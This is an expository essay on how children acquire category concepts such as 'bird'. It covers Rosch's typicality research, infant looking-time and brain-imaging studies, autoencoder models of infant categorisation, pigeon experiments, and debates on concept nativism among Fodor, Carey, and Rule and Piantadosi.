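# How children learn category concepts such as "bird" from parents, peers and their own minds, and what this says about concepts in learning systems

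## What is the concept of a bird, and where could a child get it?

A concept is a mental representation that a person uses to pick out a set of things and reason about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts", though philosophers and psychologists still argue about what sort of thing they are. Children acquire them quickly. *Word Learning* (Frank, 2024) reports that infants show the first signs of recognizing words at about six months and usually say a first word around their first birthday, and that literate adults know between 30,000 and 60,000 words. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* notes that people learn most of their categories without careful study or instruction.

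A child in a town sees a lot of pigeons and sparrows, some picture books and perhaps a few chickens, and some years later agrees with the neighbours that a penguin is a bird and a bat is not. That agreement may come partly from how human minds work, partly from what the child has seen, and partly from what parents and other children have said. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to separate these contributions. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, which learn from data to sort pictures of birds and to use the word "bird".

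### The animals, the idea and the word

In everyday talk, "bird" can mean a category, a concept or a word. The category is the set of actual animals that people treat as alike, such as robins, ducks and penguins. The concept is in a person's head. The word is a sound that English speakers attach to the concept, while French speakers use *oiseau*.

People seem to have concepts they have no word for, according to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They can also know a word without having the concept. Frank gives the example of a child who knows that "gazelle" names an animal but not which animal. Two people can also share the concept of a bird even if one of them knows far more about birds.

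### Why a definition does not do the job

The oldest theory holds that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else fully meets. "Feathered flying things" is an obvious definition of birds. The essay *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* uses that phrase even though penguins don't fit it, arguing that a definition only has to lead the listener to the right cluster of animals.

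Dropping "flying" improves the definition. Every living species of bird has feathers and no other living animal does, which might satisfy a zoologist, but a plucked chicken is still a bird. *Concepts*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes a deeper problem. If membership only requires meeting the conditions, all members should be equally good members, but people treat some as better examples than others.

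In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people see some members of a category as better examples than others. In her paper *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), 209 students rated 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including birds, by how well they fitted the student's idea of the category. The scale ran from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. The students found the task sensible and agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher.

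Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise with 50 raters per category. Robins averaged 2.16, ducks 3.94, chickens 4.32 and vultures 4.74. Their averages for birds correlated with Rosch's at only 0.71, against 0.94 for clothing, so the exact order of the birds is not something to lean on. Their instructions have an interesting twist, though. They told the raters to imagine teaching a child what a dog is, and to give the better ratings to the dogs they would point out. If parents choose their examples in the same way, children's first lessons lean towards robins. (Nobody in this study taught a child anything.)

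Typicality is how good an example of a category a member is, and it affects more than ratings. People agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and a fact about robins supports a conclusion about all birds better than the same fact about penguins. Familiarity alone does not explain typicality. According to the MIT slides, people see more chickens than catbirds, but the catbird is still the more typical bird.

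Rosch and Mervis (1975) offered an explanation in *Family Resemblances*. They had 400 students list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit. Only one attribute was true of all 20 members in four of the categories, and no attribute was in the other two. Overlapping attributes held each category together, as in a family where some members share a nose and others a chin. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, then added up the weights for each member. People had rated the members with high totals as the most typical.

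Birds were not among the six categories, and they do have feathers in common, so the finding about missing common attributes does not directly apply to them, but the account of typicality does. A robin is small, flies, sings and nests in trees, as many other birds do. A penguin does none of this, and the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* adds that it swims expertly with wings that look and act like fins, which is more typical of a fish.

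The boundary of the category "bird" is not simply a cutoff in typicality either. A bat has wings and flies, so in those respects it resembles a robin more than a penguin does, but an adult who knows some biology will say that only the penguin is a bird. Rosch's rating scale could not have revealed this boundary, because a rating of 7 meant either a very poor member or something that "is not a member at all".

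Some categories have blurred boundaries. Thompson Rivers University's *The Elements of Cognition* describes a study in which people answered questions such as whether an olive is a fruit, then answered them again later. They changed their answers on borderline items up to 22% of the time.

### Why "bird" and not "animal" or "robin"

A robin can be called a "robin", a "bird" or an "animal". Describing earlier experiments by Rosch and others, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) report that people shown a picture said "bird" most often, and were also quickest to confirm that a picture belonged to a category at this middle level, which psychologists call the basic level.

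Rosch (1978), in *Principles of Categorization*, explains the concept of a bird by the way attributes go together in the world as people perceive it. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, so anyone who sees wings can make a good guess about the animal's other attributes. Rosch uses a measure called cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Suppose a child has seen ten winged animals: eight birds, a bat and a butterfly. The validity of wings as a cue to "bird" is then 0.8, while the validity of feathers is 1. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of the validities of its attributes.

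That figure peaks at the level of "bird". It is low for "animal", whose members have little in common, and for "robin", because most of what is true of robins is also true of sparrows. When Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list attributes, the lists were much longer for "chair" than for "furniture", but not significantly longer for "kitchen chair" than for "chair". Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, found that people name a great many parts at this middle, or "basic", level, which for a bird would include wings and a beak.

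Rosch had expected the basic level for living things to be "oak", but found it one step higher, at "tree". She attributed this to her subjects not knowing enough about oaks. If she is right, the basic level depends on the person as well as on the plants and animals, and someone who grew up among birdwatchers might have a different one.

Rosch's principles concern the categories that a culture has, and she did not offer them as a theory of how children acquire those categories. She also allowed that people may see "wings" as a separate attribute partly because their culture already has the category "bird". The attributes from which a child is supposed to build the concept may therefore come partly from other people.

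### Four parts of a concept

So "having the concept of a bird" is several achievements, and it is easier to ask where they come from one at a time.

- The grouping: treating certain animals as alike, with or without a word for them.
- The name, or label: the word that goes with the grouping.
- The boundary: which cases count. Penguins do, bats do not.
- The kind knowledge: beliefs about what birds share, including things nobody can see from the outside, such as what their bones are like.

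A child can have some of these and lack others. A two-year-old who says "duck" for every bird may group birds as adults do but use the wrong name. Another may use "bird" correctly for everything in the garden but misplace the category's boundary and be wrong about penguins. Kind knowledge includes a sense of which facts carry over to which other animals, as well as the facts themselves. In an example from the MIT slides, people who learn that a robin has "semasoid" bones (a made-up word) expect a sparrow to have them, but not a bug. If they learn instead that the robin has caught an intestinal virus, they expect the bug to have it, since the robin might have eaten the bug.

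Each part of the concept could have a different source. A child has to get the name from other people, since nobody can learn the English word "bird" just by watching robins. The child might be able to form the grouping without any help. The sources of the boundary and the kind knowledge are harder to guess. A child can see a bird lay an egg, but somebody probably has to tell them that a bat belongs with mice.

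### Where the parts could come from

The first candidate is innate structure, meaning whatever is present without being learned from experience. It may appear only after birth, as adult teeth do. It could be as simple as a tendency to notice shape and movement or as rich as a ready-made idea of an animal. The most radical claim is that virtually all concepts are innate, which Rule and Piantadosi (2025) dispute in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. The second candidate is the child's own experience of birds and pictures of birds.

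The remaining candidates are people, whom researchers in cultural evolution sort by generation. Vertical transmission is learning from one's parents. Oblique transmission is learning from other adults, such as a grandmother, a teacher or a picture-book author. Horizontal transmission is learning from one's own generation, which for a child includes friends, classmates, siblings and cousins. These terms describe only who the child learned from, not how. A father is a vertical source whether he points at a duck and says "duck" or his child overhears him talking about pigeons.

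### What pointing leaves open

Pointing at something and naming it leaves open what the name means, which is a problem for the simplest account of how parents teach words. If someone points at a rabbit and says "rabbit", the listener has to work out that the word does not mean the rabbit's leg, "furry", or "undetached rabbit parts". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem, and Frank restates it for word learning.

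When a parent points to a robin on a fence and says "bird", the word might likewise mean robins, animals, this one robin, red things, or things on fences. More pointing helps, but less than one might think. Even if we leave aside legs and colours and suppose the child knows that the word picks out some set of animals from among a hundred, there are $2^{100}$ possible meanings, a number with 31 digits, because each animal is either in the set or out of it. Each time a parent says whether another animal is a bird, half of the remaining meanings are ruled out. After ten animals there are still $2^{90}$ left, a number with 28 digits. To get down to one meaning by elimination alone, the parent would have to go through all hundred animals, and the child still wouldn't know whether the hundred-and-first was a bird.

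Corrections do not escape this. "No, that's a bat" is one more labelled animal and removes half of what remains, like any other.

Children do not learn this way. They must find some meanings far more plausible than others before the parent has finished pointing, so even a child with very attentive parents contributes something the parents did not supply. Experiments and formal models are needed to explain why children favor those meanings.

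### The parents had to get it somewhere

A second argument, from history, supports a similar conclusion. Not every child can have got the whole concept of a bird from its parents, because there have not always been people. At some point, somebody must have grouped birds together without being told to.

The concept of a bird quite plausibly took shape over thousands of years, with each generation adjusting it slightly, so there may have been no single moment when it began. But in every adjustment a learner did something other than copy, so copying still can't fully explain where the concept came from.

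Any sound could have served as the name for birds, and once a community has settled on one, copying explains why each new child uses it. Copying also explains why a child's grouping of animals matches the parents', but not why people group birds together in the first place. Rosch opens her 1978 chapter with a fictional encyclopedia, from the writer Jorge Luis Borges, in which one class of animals is those belonging to the emperor and another is those that have just broken a vase. She says no culture actually sorts animals like that, which would be hard to explain if copying alone held groupings in place.

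Something else must keep these concepts stable, and it could be in the world or in the mind. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* takes the first view, that birds really do form a cluster and people formed the category by observing it. The second view is that human minds are predisposed to notice some clusters and ignore others. The argument about parents doesn't favor either view, and both may well be true. It also doesn't show that parents contribute little. A child could learn nearly everything it knows about birds from its family, even though passing knowledge down the generations can't explain where all of it first came from.

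### How to ask an infant

The clearest way to find out whether children need a category's name to form the grouping is to test children who do not yet understand the word. Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure where they look, using the fact that infants tend to look longer at new things than at familiar ones. In the version that *Does Human Touch Facilitate Object Categorization in 6-to-9-Month-Old Infants?* describes, the infant first sees eight different pictures from one category, such as dinosaurs, one at a time. Some researchers also check whether the infant looks less as this familiarisation phase goes on, which would be a sign that the pictures are starting to seem alike. Then two new pictures appear side by side, a ninth dinosaur and a fish. The researchers divide the time spent looking at the fish by the time spent looking at both. An infant who looks at the fish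 for six seconds and at the dinosaur for four scores 0.6, and a group of infants with no preference would average 0.5. Since the infant has seen neither picture before, a reliable preference for the fish suggests that the new dinosaur seems familiar. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* describes the infant as having formed a grouping that includes the new dinosaur and excludes the fish. However, the infant may have formed that grouping during the experiment, from the eight pictures, and it might still include crocodiles. The inference also assumes, as *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* points out, that babies' gazes are not random and reflect what is going on in their minds.

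## Do infants and animals group birds together before anyone names them?

Infants of three or four months are too young to recognize the word "bird", so any grouping they form must come from something else. *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories* (Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz, 1993) used the looking method with infants of this age and photographs from guidebooks to dogs, cats and North American birds. Each of 32 infants saw twelve dogs or twelve cats, two at a time for 15 seconds. Then a new animal of the same kind appeared next to a bird. Infants who had seen dogs spent 62% of their looking time on the bird, and infants who had seen cats spent 64%, where 50% would mean no preference. All the animals were about the same size in the photographs, so size can't explain the result.

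A separate group of 36 infants, who had seen no pictures beforehand, looked at birds about half the time, so the infants in the main experiment weren't simply showing a general liking for birds. Another 32 could tell a new dog or cat from one they had just been looking at, which rules out the possibility that a new dog seemed familiar only because infants couldn't tell dogs apart. Oddly, looking time in the main experiment hardly fell over the six familiarisation trials. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the pictures, which kept the infants interested even as they were learning.

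These infants grouped dogs or cats and left birds out, which doesn't show that they group birds together. Colombo and colleagues (1987) came closer to testing that by showing six-month-olds line drawings of different birds. The infants then preferred a new horse to a new bird. So infants can group birds together and exclude horses, though horses are easy to tell from birds.

### Groupings that follow the pictures

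Cats and dogs are a harder test because they look alike. When Quinn and colleagues paired a new cat with a new dog, infants who had seen cats looked at the dog 65% of the time, but infants who had seen dogs looked at the cat 50% of the time. The infants' grouping of cats seemed to exclude dogs, while their grouping of dogs seemed to include cats. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, because each group had only twelve infants and scores varied widely among those who had seen dogs. The dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats. When the researchers chose less varied dogs, two new groups of infants looked at the cat 63% and 65% of the time.

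French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, explained the lopsided result with an autoencoder, an artificial neural network whose task is to reproduce its own input. The input was ten measurements of an animal in a photograph, such as leg length, nose width and the distance between the eyes. The network had to pass these through eight internal units and give back the same ten numbers. This is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict or match parts of its own input, so nobody had to tell it which animals were cats. Its error on an animal was

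$$E = \max_i |y_i - x_i|,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th measurement and $y_i$ is the network's output for it. The researchers used this error as a stand-in for looking time. Infants look longer at things they represent poorly, and a network needs more training on things it reproduces poorly.

To see where the lopsidedness comes from, suppose dogs' noses range from 2 to 10 centimetres and cats' from 3 to 5. A cat with a 4-centimetre nose could pass for a dog, but a dog with a 9-centimetre nose could not pass for a cat. The measurements from the 1993 photographs mostly had this pattern, so a network trained on dogs reproduced a new cat quite well, while one trained on cats did badly on a new dog.

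If that explanation is right, changing the photographs should change the results. In simulations, the asymmetry reversed when French and colleagues used very varied cats and very similar dogs, and disappeared when they used cats and dogs whose measurements overlapped little. New groups of three- to four-month-olds behaved as the simulations predicted. Each percentage below comes from twelve infants.

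| Photographs | After cats, looking at a new dog | After dogs, looking at a new cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cats mostly within the dogs' range (Quinn and colleagues) | 65% | 50% |
| Dogs mostly within the cats' range (French and colleagues) | 56% | 73% |
| Neither within the other's range (French and colleagues) | 61% | 63% |

The 50% and the 56% do not differ reliably from chance. The other four figures do.

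Ten adults sorted the photographs in the last two rows into cats and dogs, and none made more than one mistake in a set of 36. Adults could therefore tell the cats from the dogs whichever photographs the researchers chose, but the infants' groupings changed with the choice. French and colleagues conclude that the infants formed the groupings during the task, from the dozen pictures they saw, and did not draw on anything they already knew about cats. The researchers allow that infants might have such knowledge but fail to use it in this task.

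An earlier version of the network predicted that the asymmetry would persist when infants saw a mixture of cats and dogs during familiarisation, and Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000) confirmed this in *A connectionist account of asymmetric category learning in early infancy*. A confirmed prediction is better evidence for a model than a fit to results already known. The network may still be the wrong model for three- to four-month-olds, because Mermillod and colleagues (2013) argue that the original version describes older infants better. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) reports that infants this age can tell the two animals apart by outline, without seeing eyes or noses.

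Applied to birds, this account predicts that an infant who has seen only sparrows and robins will form a narrower group, perhaps excluding ducks, than an infant who has also seen ducks and owls.

### Birds and aeroplanes

The psychologist Jean Mandler accepts that three-month-olds can sort pictures but doubts that this has much to do with concepts. In *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy* (2000), she separates knowing what something looks like from knowing what it is. She argues that the visual system works out what things look like automatically, while concepts come from paying attention to what things do. For example, an infant might notice that some things start moving by themselves and respond to other things, and so form a first, vague concept of an animal.

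In *Concept formation in infancy*, Mandler and McDonough (1993) let infants aged 7 to 11 months handle small realistic models, one at a time. After several models from one category, they gave the infant a model from another and checked whether the infant examined it for longer. From nine months, infants treated birds and aeroplanes as different, even though all the models had outstretched wings, similar shapes and the same texture. Yet infants in this age range did not distinguish dogs from rabbits, or even from fish.

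That is strange if grouping simply improves with age, since three-month-olds can separate cats from dogs in photographs. Mandler suggests that older infants do worse here because they have begun to think about what the objects are, and their first ideas are crude. The infant treats a dog and a fish as the same sort of thing because both are animals, but treats an aeroplane as something different.

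The birds and the aeroplanes may still have differed in ways an infant could see. Mandler agrees that infants use features such as eyes to recognise an animal, and these would remain even if the wings and texture matched. The results also depend on the procedure. Waxman and Markow (1995) gave 12-month-olds the same kind of task, and the infants distinguished cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. Mandler replies that Waxman and Markow used only half as many familiarisation trials, and that other investigators confirmed that infants group animals together on this task.

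Infants sometimes rely on appearance alone even when they can handle the objects. Mareschal, Powell and Volein (2004) gave infants as old as nine months toy cats and dogs to examine, and found asymmetries like those with the photographs. French and colleagues think that infants use the same general-purpose processes for toys as for pictures. In their view, infants first group things by appearance and later add facts that they can't see.

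Mandler objects that nobody has explained how grouping things by appearance turns into grouping them by kind. She also complains that the perceptual account is too flexible, because its proponents can cite shape in one experiment, texture in the next and curved outlines in a third, without predicting which of them infants will use.

Infants' inferences are better evidence of concepts than their sorting, because someone who has a concept should expect things of its members. Mandler and McDonough had infants imitate simple events with models to see how far they would extend what they had watched. The infants generalised broadly, across a whole domain such as animals. Mandler argues that if infants expect animals to drink and vehicles not to, it is hard to see why curved outlines alone would lead them to expect this. This is a stronger argument for early concepts than the aeroplane findings,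 although an infant could perhaps have learned that things with faces drink.

Whoever is right, the aeroplane experiment is weak evidence that infants group birds together, because a nine-month-old who separates a bird from an aeroplane may see the bird only as an animal. Mandler and McDonough later found that infants do distinguish dogs from birds, but Mandler thinks shape alone might explain it. In another experiment, she put a mixed set of models in front of children aged one and a half to two and recorded the order in which they touched them. The children treated dogs differently from birds and from fish, but not from rabbits.

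### Two-month-olds in a scanner

Brain imaging lets researchers study infants without relying on how long they look. Rhodri Cusack's group at Trinity College Dublin used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. According to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026), the group recruited 130 two-month-olds, who lay awake on a beanbag in sound-cancelling headphones and looked at pictures from twelve categories, including birds, cats, trees, shopping carts and rubber ducks.

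*Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each category had three pictures. Each picture stayed on the screen for three seconds, growing from half to full size to keep the infants' attention. Most infants managed about ten minutes of scanning. After the researchers excluded scans with too much head movement, 101 infants remained. Seventeen adults saw the same pictures. The researchers rescanned 44 of the infants at nine months, according to The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* (2026).

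The analysis treats two pictures as alike in a part of the brain if they produce similar patterns of activity there. O'Doherty and colleagues compared all 630 pairs of the 36 pictures to test whether the pairs that were alike for infants were also alike for adults. The correlation between infants and adults was 0.58 in the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognize objects. Pictures from the same category also produced more similar patterns there than pictures from different categories, and the match with adults was closer at nine months. The two-month-olds showed no sign of categories in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, an area that supports the perception of shape.

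A two-month-old's brain responds to different birds in similar ways. But three birds also look more like each other than like a shopping cart, and the correlation with adults was even higher, at 0.79, in the early visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges. So the scans don't settle the argument between Mandler and her critics. Clíona O'Doherty, the study's lead author, says in the Trinity College Dublin statement that the infants' minds were already "figuring out to which category" things belonged. In The Transmitter, she leaves open whether infants who can distinguish a cat know what it is.

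Two-month-olds' behaviour seems to show broader categories than their brain activity does. Quinn and Johnson (1998) found that infants this age separated pictures of mammals from furniture but not cats from other mammals. Babies have also seen a good deal by two months, and the researchers chose categories that they would typically have seen already.

### Pigeons that sort photographs

*Avian Visual Cognition* argues that grouping does not require language, because animals do it in many experiments, a lot of them with pigeons. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland began this work in 1964, when they trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons became highly accurate within a few sessions of 80 trials. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable did the same with trees, and the pigeons went on to sort slides they had never seen, which they could not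 have done just by memorising the training slides. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) note that pigeons have since learned to categorise flowers, cars, chairs, cats and dogs.

"Bird" turned out to be harder. Roberts and Mazmanian (1988) set pigeons and squirrel monkeys problems at three levels: kingfishers against other birds, birds against other animals, and animals against things that are not animals. Both species learned to pick out animals. Both failed to learn birds, even with extra training, and had less trouble with kingfishers. (Being a bird was apparently no help.)

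People name things most readily at the level of "bird", so the animals' difficulty with it is surprising. Lazareva, Soto and Wasserman (2010) offer a likely reason. Members of a broad category such as "animal" vary a lot, but they have little in common with things outside it. Birds vary too, yet they share eyes, legs and much else with the other animals in the experiment. Kingfishers at least look alike. On this view, the difficulty depends on how much the two sets of pictures overlap, as it did for infants with cats and dogs.

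Later experiments had more success at the middle level. Kendrick, Wright and Cook (1990) found that pigeons could learn to separate birds from mammals if trained on enough examples, in this case 35. But Cook and colleagues argue that pigeons probably solve such problems using a few visual features, which for birds and mammals may include the angle of the body. A pigeon that relies on this angle can sort nearly every photograph correctly without having anything like a person's concept of a bird.

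Vonk and MacDonald tested apes with photographs of their own kind, of primates and of animals in general. A gorilla had some difficulty with the middle level, primates, but orangutans learned it quickly and immediately sorted new pictures better than chance.

These animals all got food for correct choices. A pigeon could learn from the food which photographs belonged together, much as a child learns from a parent who says "yes, that's a bird." So the experiments show that an animal can learn a category without language, but they don't show that it would form that category by itself. The infants in the looking experiments got no reward or correction, so their groupings are better evidence of what a mind does unprompted.

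### Penguins, bats and eggs

Adults count penguins as birds and exclude bats regardless of which birds they have seen recently, whereas a dozen photographs can shift the boundary of a three-month-old's category. Looking experiments also show only that an infant's grouping excludes the particular animals the researchers tested. Quinn and colleagues point out that proving infants have the adult category "cat" would require testing it against every other basic-level category of animal, which is impossible.

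Grouping by appearance might well put flying bats with robins and leave out penguins. Names can change how children group things before they can talk. In *Labels constructively shape object categories in 10-month-old infants*, Althaus and Westermann (2016) found that infants split one series of drawings into two groups when they heard two names for it.

Infants and pigeons are even further from having kind knowledge of birds. Quinn and colleagues presume that young infants know little about dogs beyond their surface features, and a pigeon can get its food reward without knowing that birds lay eggs. The infants who imitated Mandler and McDonough's events come closest. An infant who expects animals to drink has a piece of kind knowledge, but it is about animals in general, dogs as much as robins.

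## How much of the concept is built in at birth?

Three-month-olds can form a grouping from a dozen photographs. Something must already be built in for them to do this, and some philosophers think a great deal is. Jerry Fodor took the most extreme position. His work in the 1970s and early 1980s led to the conclusion that nearly every concept with a one-word name is innate, including BIRD and CARBURETOR. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) According to *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015), hardly anyone accepts this, even among people who think much of the mind is innate. But the flaw in Fodor's argument is surprisingly hard to identify, and attempts to do so have clarified what "built in" could mean.

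### Fodor's argument

In a typical concept-learning experiment, a person sees coloured shapes, hears which of them are "daxes", and eventually works out that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor asked what this person has really learned. They could not have tested the idea that daxes are small or red unless they could already think of things as small, as red, and as one or the other. Weiskopf, in *The origins of concepts*, sets the argument out in steps, which come to this:

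1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis and test it against evidence.
2. Nobody can form the hypothesis without already having the concept.
3. So anyone who "learns" a concept had it beforehand.

To guess that the word "bird" applies to birds, a child must already be able to think about birds. Each robin or penguin that a parent names only makes the child more or less sure of the guess. Even Carey, an opponent of Fodor's, grants in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* that a child deciding whether a new word means animals, dogs or dalmatians needs all three concepts first.

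Fodor doubted that children assemble BIRD from simpler concepts, because he thought hardly any everyday concept has a definition. He reviewed attempts by linguists, philosophers and psychologists to define ordinary words and concluded that all had failed, apart from a few technical cases such as PRIME NUMBER. Typical examples did not solve the problem either, because they don't combine as concepts do in thoughts. Combining the most typical brown thing with the most typical cow does not give the most typical brown cow. If BIRD is not made of simpler concepts, it is primitive, and nobody can learn it by putting parts together.

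Fodor proposed that experience "triggers" an innate concept, making it available without serving as evidence for anything, so his view does not imply that babies think about carburettors. In principle, the sight of a swan could trigger SATURN. Weiskopf finds this hard to believe as a general account, since people get TIGER from tigers, pictures of tigers and teachers who talk about tigers, which would be a strange coincidence if any experience could trigger it. The same objection applies to BIRD.

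Fodor had doubts too, and wrote in 1981, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008, as Rule and Piantadosi explain, he had come to hold that nobody can learn any concept, even an obviously complex one such as GREEN OR TRIANGULAR. But he no longer inferred that all concepts are innate, because there might be ways of acquiring a concept that don't count as learning. On this view, a child would learn from experience that birds are usually small and fly and sing. The child's brain would then get from this stereotype to the concept BIRD by a purely neurological process, about which Fodor said very little.

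### Learning without a hypothesis

Weiskopf disputes the first step of the argument, because people learn many things without testing hypotheses. With practice, someone can learn to recognise at a glance a complicated shape that was once hard to tell from similar ones, without confirming any hypothesis about it. Weiskopf counts any lasting, useful change in the mind as learning if the environment causes it through a psychological process. If that is right, a child who looks at enough birds might learn to pick them out without ever guessing what they have in common.

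In 2002, Laurence and Margolis made a more specific proposal, which Rule and Piantadosi summarise. Children tend to sort things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden nature. So when a child sees an animal with an unfamiliar shape, the child creates a new mental symbol for animals of that kind, then connects it with further examples. The symbol is new, though the two tendencies might be innate. Fodor could reply that a mind has to represent shapes and hidden natures somehow, so the child still starts with something. That is true, but it requires far less to be innate than if children were born with concepts such as BIRD, DACHSHUND and CARBURETOR. Laurence and Margolis offered the proposal as a sketch of a possible answer.

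### Carey: objects and agents first

The psychologist Susan Carey thinks that children start with a few innate concepts and build radically new ones. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, she argues for three innate systems, which she calls core cognition, that deal with objects, agents (things that act on goals) and number. None of them deals specifically with birds. An infant watching a sparrow could take it to be one continuous thing that still exists when it hops behind a flowerpot, and could see that it is after the crumbs, but the infant could understand a cat in the same way.

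Much of Carey's evidence about objects comes from two-month-olds, who have had some time to learn. She gives three reasons for thinking that they didn't learn the concept of an object. Newly hatched chicks also represent objects, so such a system can evidently evolve. By two months, infants have seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times but have rarely seen anything go into a container, yet they start to make sense of both kinds of event at the same age. If they were learning from examples, containers should take longer. Carey also knows of no way for a creature without language to construct the concept out of shapes, colours and movements. This last reason is weaker, since somebody may yet find a way. The evidence about agents comes from infants of five months or more, who have had more time to learn.

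Mandler assumes that less is built in than Carey does. She thinks infants form their first idea of an animal by attending to how things move. Carey accepts that an infant could extract a pattern from movements, but asks what would turn that pattern into the thought that something has a goal.

Carey also says that many of the features adults list for birds, such as wings, beaks, nests and eggs, are "no less abstract and no less theory-laden" than BIRD itself, though she agrees that they predict which birds people find typical. To understand that birds lay eggs, a child has to know that a young animal can hatch from an egg, which is not obvious from looking at one. Even WING takes some sophistication, because it has to cover both a sparrow's wing and a penguin's flipper. So a theory that children learn BIRD by adding up these features still has to explain how they learn the features. French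 and colleagues' neural network started with simpler features, such as leg length and nose width, but the researchers supplied the measurements.

Carey's explanation of how people get new concepts is "Quinian bootstrapping", named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Pulling yourself up by your own bootstraps is impossible, and *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* uses the term because many have thought this kind of learning impossible too. In the main example, counting, a child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a list of words without much meaning. The child then matches the first few words to small sets of things, which even infants can represent, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. The resulting concept of a number such as seventeen goes beyond anything in the innate systems.

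Children might learn the concept "bird" in a similar way. They could learn the word first, as a placeholder, and attach facts about eggs and bones to it as those facts begin to make sense. This is a guess, since the detailed account of bootstrapping is about counting. Bootstrapping also requires words or other public symbols, so it can't explain what young infants do, and children depend on other people to supply the symbols.

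The philosopher Georges Rey objects that the child could in some sense represent seventeen all along, and that bootstrapping merely brought the ability into use. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that learning can create new primitives that can't be defined in terms of the old ones. She calls Rey's notion of having a concept "unproblematic, but empty". Everyone agrees that a newborn has the potential to develop whatever concepts it later develops. If that potential counts as having the concepts, then even Fodor's opponents believe that all concepts are innate.

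### Three objections from computer science

Most of Fodor's critics have tried to show that people can learn new primitive concepts. Rule and Piantadosi instead question three assumptions behind Fodor's argument: that learning a concept should make new thoughts possible in principle, that most concepts have no parts, and that a person either has a concept or doesn't.

Rule and Piantadosi start from Alan Turing's idea that some very simple systems are universal, which means that, given enough time and memory, they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn to use such systems and reason about them. If the mind is a computer and concepts are computations, then the mind can in principle form any concept. Fodor was therefore right that learning can't extend what a mind could express, but this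 would be true of any universal system and doesn't show which concepts a child has.

Real children also have limited memories, so learning can let them form hypotheses they couldn't form before. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time can't form a thought that needs six. But if it packs three of those symbols into one chunk and three into another, and gives each chunk its own symbol, it can form the thought by combining the two new symbols. In the same way, a child who has packed a lot of detail into WING and BEAK can use both in a single thought about birds.

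A defender of Fodor could reply that he acknowledged in 1975 that memory limits matter in practice, but set them aside because he was asking about minds in principle. On that question, Rule and Piantadosi agree with him. *nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, argues that every existing theory of learning explains how people choose among beliefs and takes the set of possible concepts as given. A universal mind starts with the largest possible set. Rule and Piantadosi can accept all this and still deny that the concepts are innate. A programming language can express every possible program, but nobody would say that it comes with a program for identifying birds.

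Rule and Piantadosi grant Fodor that most everyday concepts have no definition in terms of other everyday concepts, but they object that these concepts could still have smaller parts. The letter A in a computer file contains no simpler letters, but it consists of bits. Likewise, BIRD might consist of computations that nobody has a word for, which would explain why it is so hard to define. Rule and Piantadosi add that the mind has to tell DOG from CAT, so the two concepts must differ internally or in whatever larger structure they belong to.

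This shows that BIRD could have parts, but not that children build BIRD out of them. I think Fodor's defender has the stronger argument on this point, because a computation that is complex in one universal system can be primitive in another. Rule and Piantadosi also concede that the objection doesn't affect Fodor's 2008 argument, because that argument was also about complex concepts.

The most useful of the three objections concerns what it means to have a concept. Rule and Piantadosi propose that this is a matter of degree:

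$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c).$$

Here $T(c)$ is the total information needed to specify the concept $c$, and $R(c)$ is how much of it the learner still has to extract from the environment. Both are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Their illustration is a word processor and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist has to supply nearly all of it. If the program has nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the typist only has to press them in the right order, which takes $\log_2 19! \approx 57$ bits. The program already has the rest. (For a version with a button for each of 4,850 sentences, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits. That figure uses natural logarithms; in bits it is about 52,400, so this program possesses about 91% of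 the book and not 94%.)

If the child who has to work out which of 100 animals are birds has no preference among the $2^{100}$ possible meanings, she needs 100 bits, one for each animal, so $T$ and $R$ are both 100 and the degree of possession is zero. Suppose instead that her mind strongly favours sets of animals that look and move alike, so that only 1,024 sets are plausible, all equally so, and the birds are one of them. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, she needs only ten bits to pick out the right set, and she already possesses the other 90 before she has ever thought about birds.

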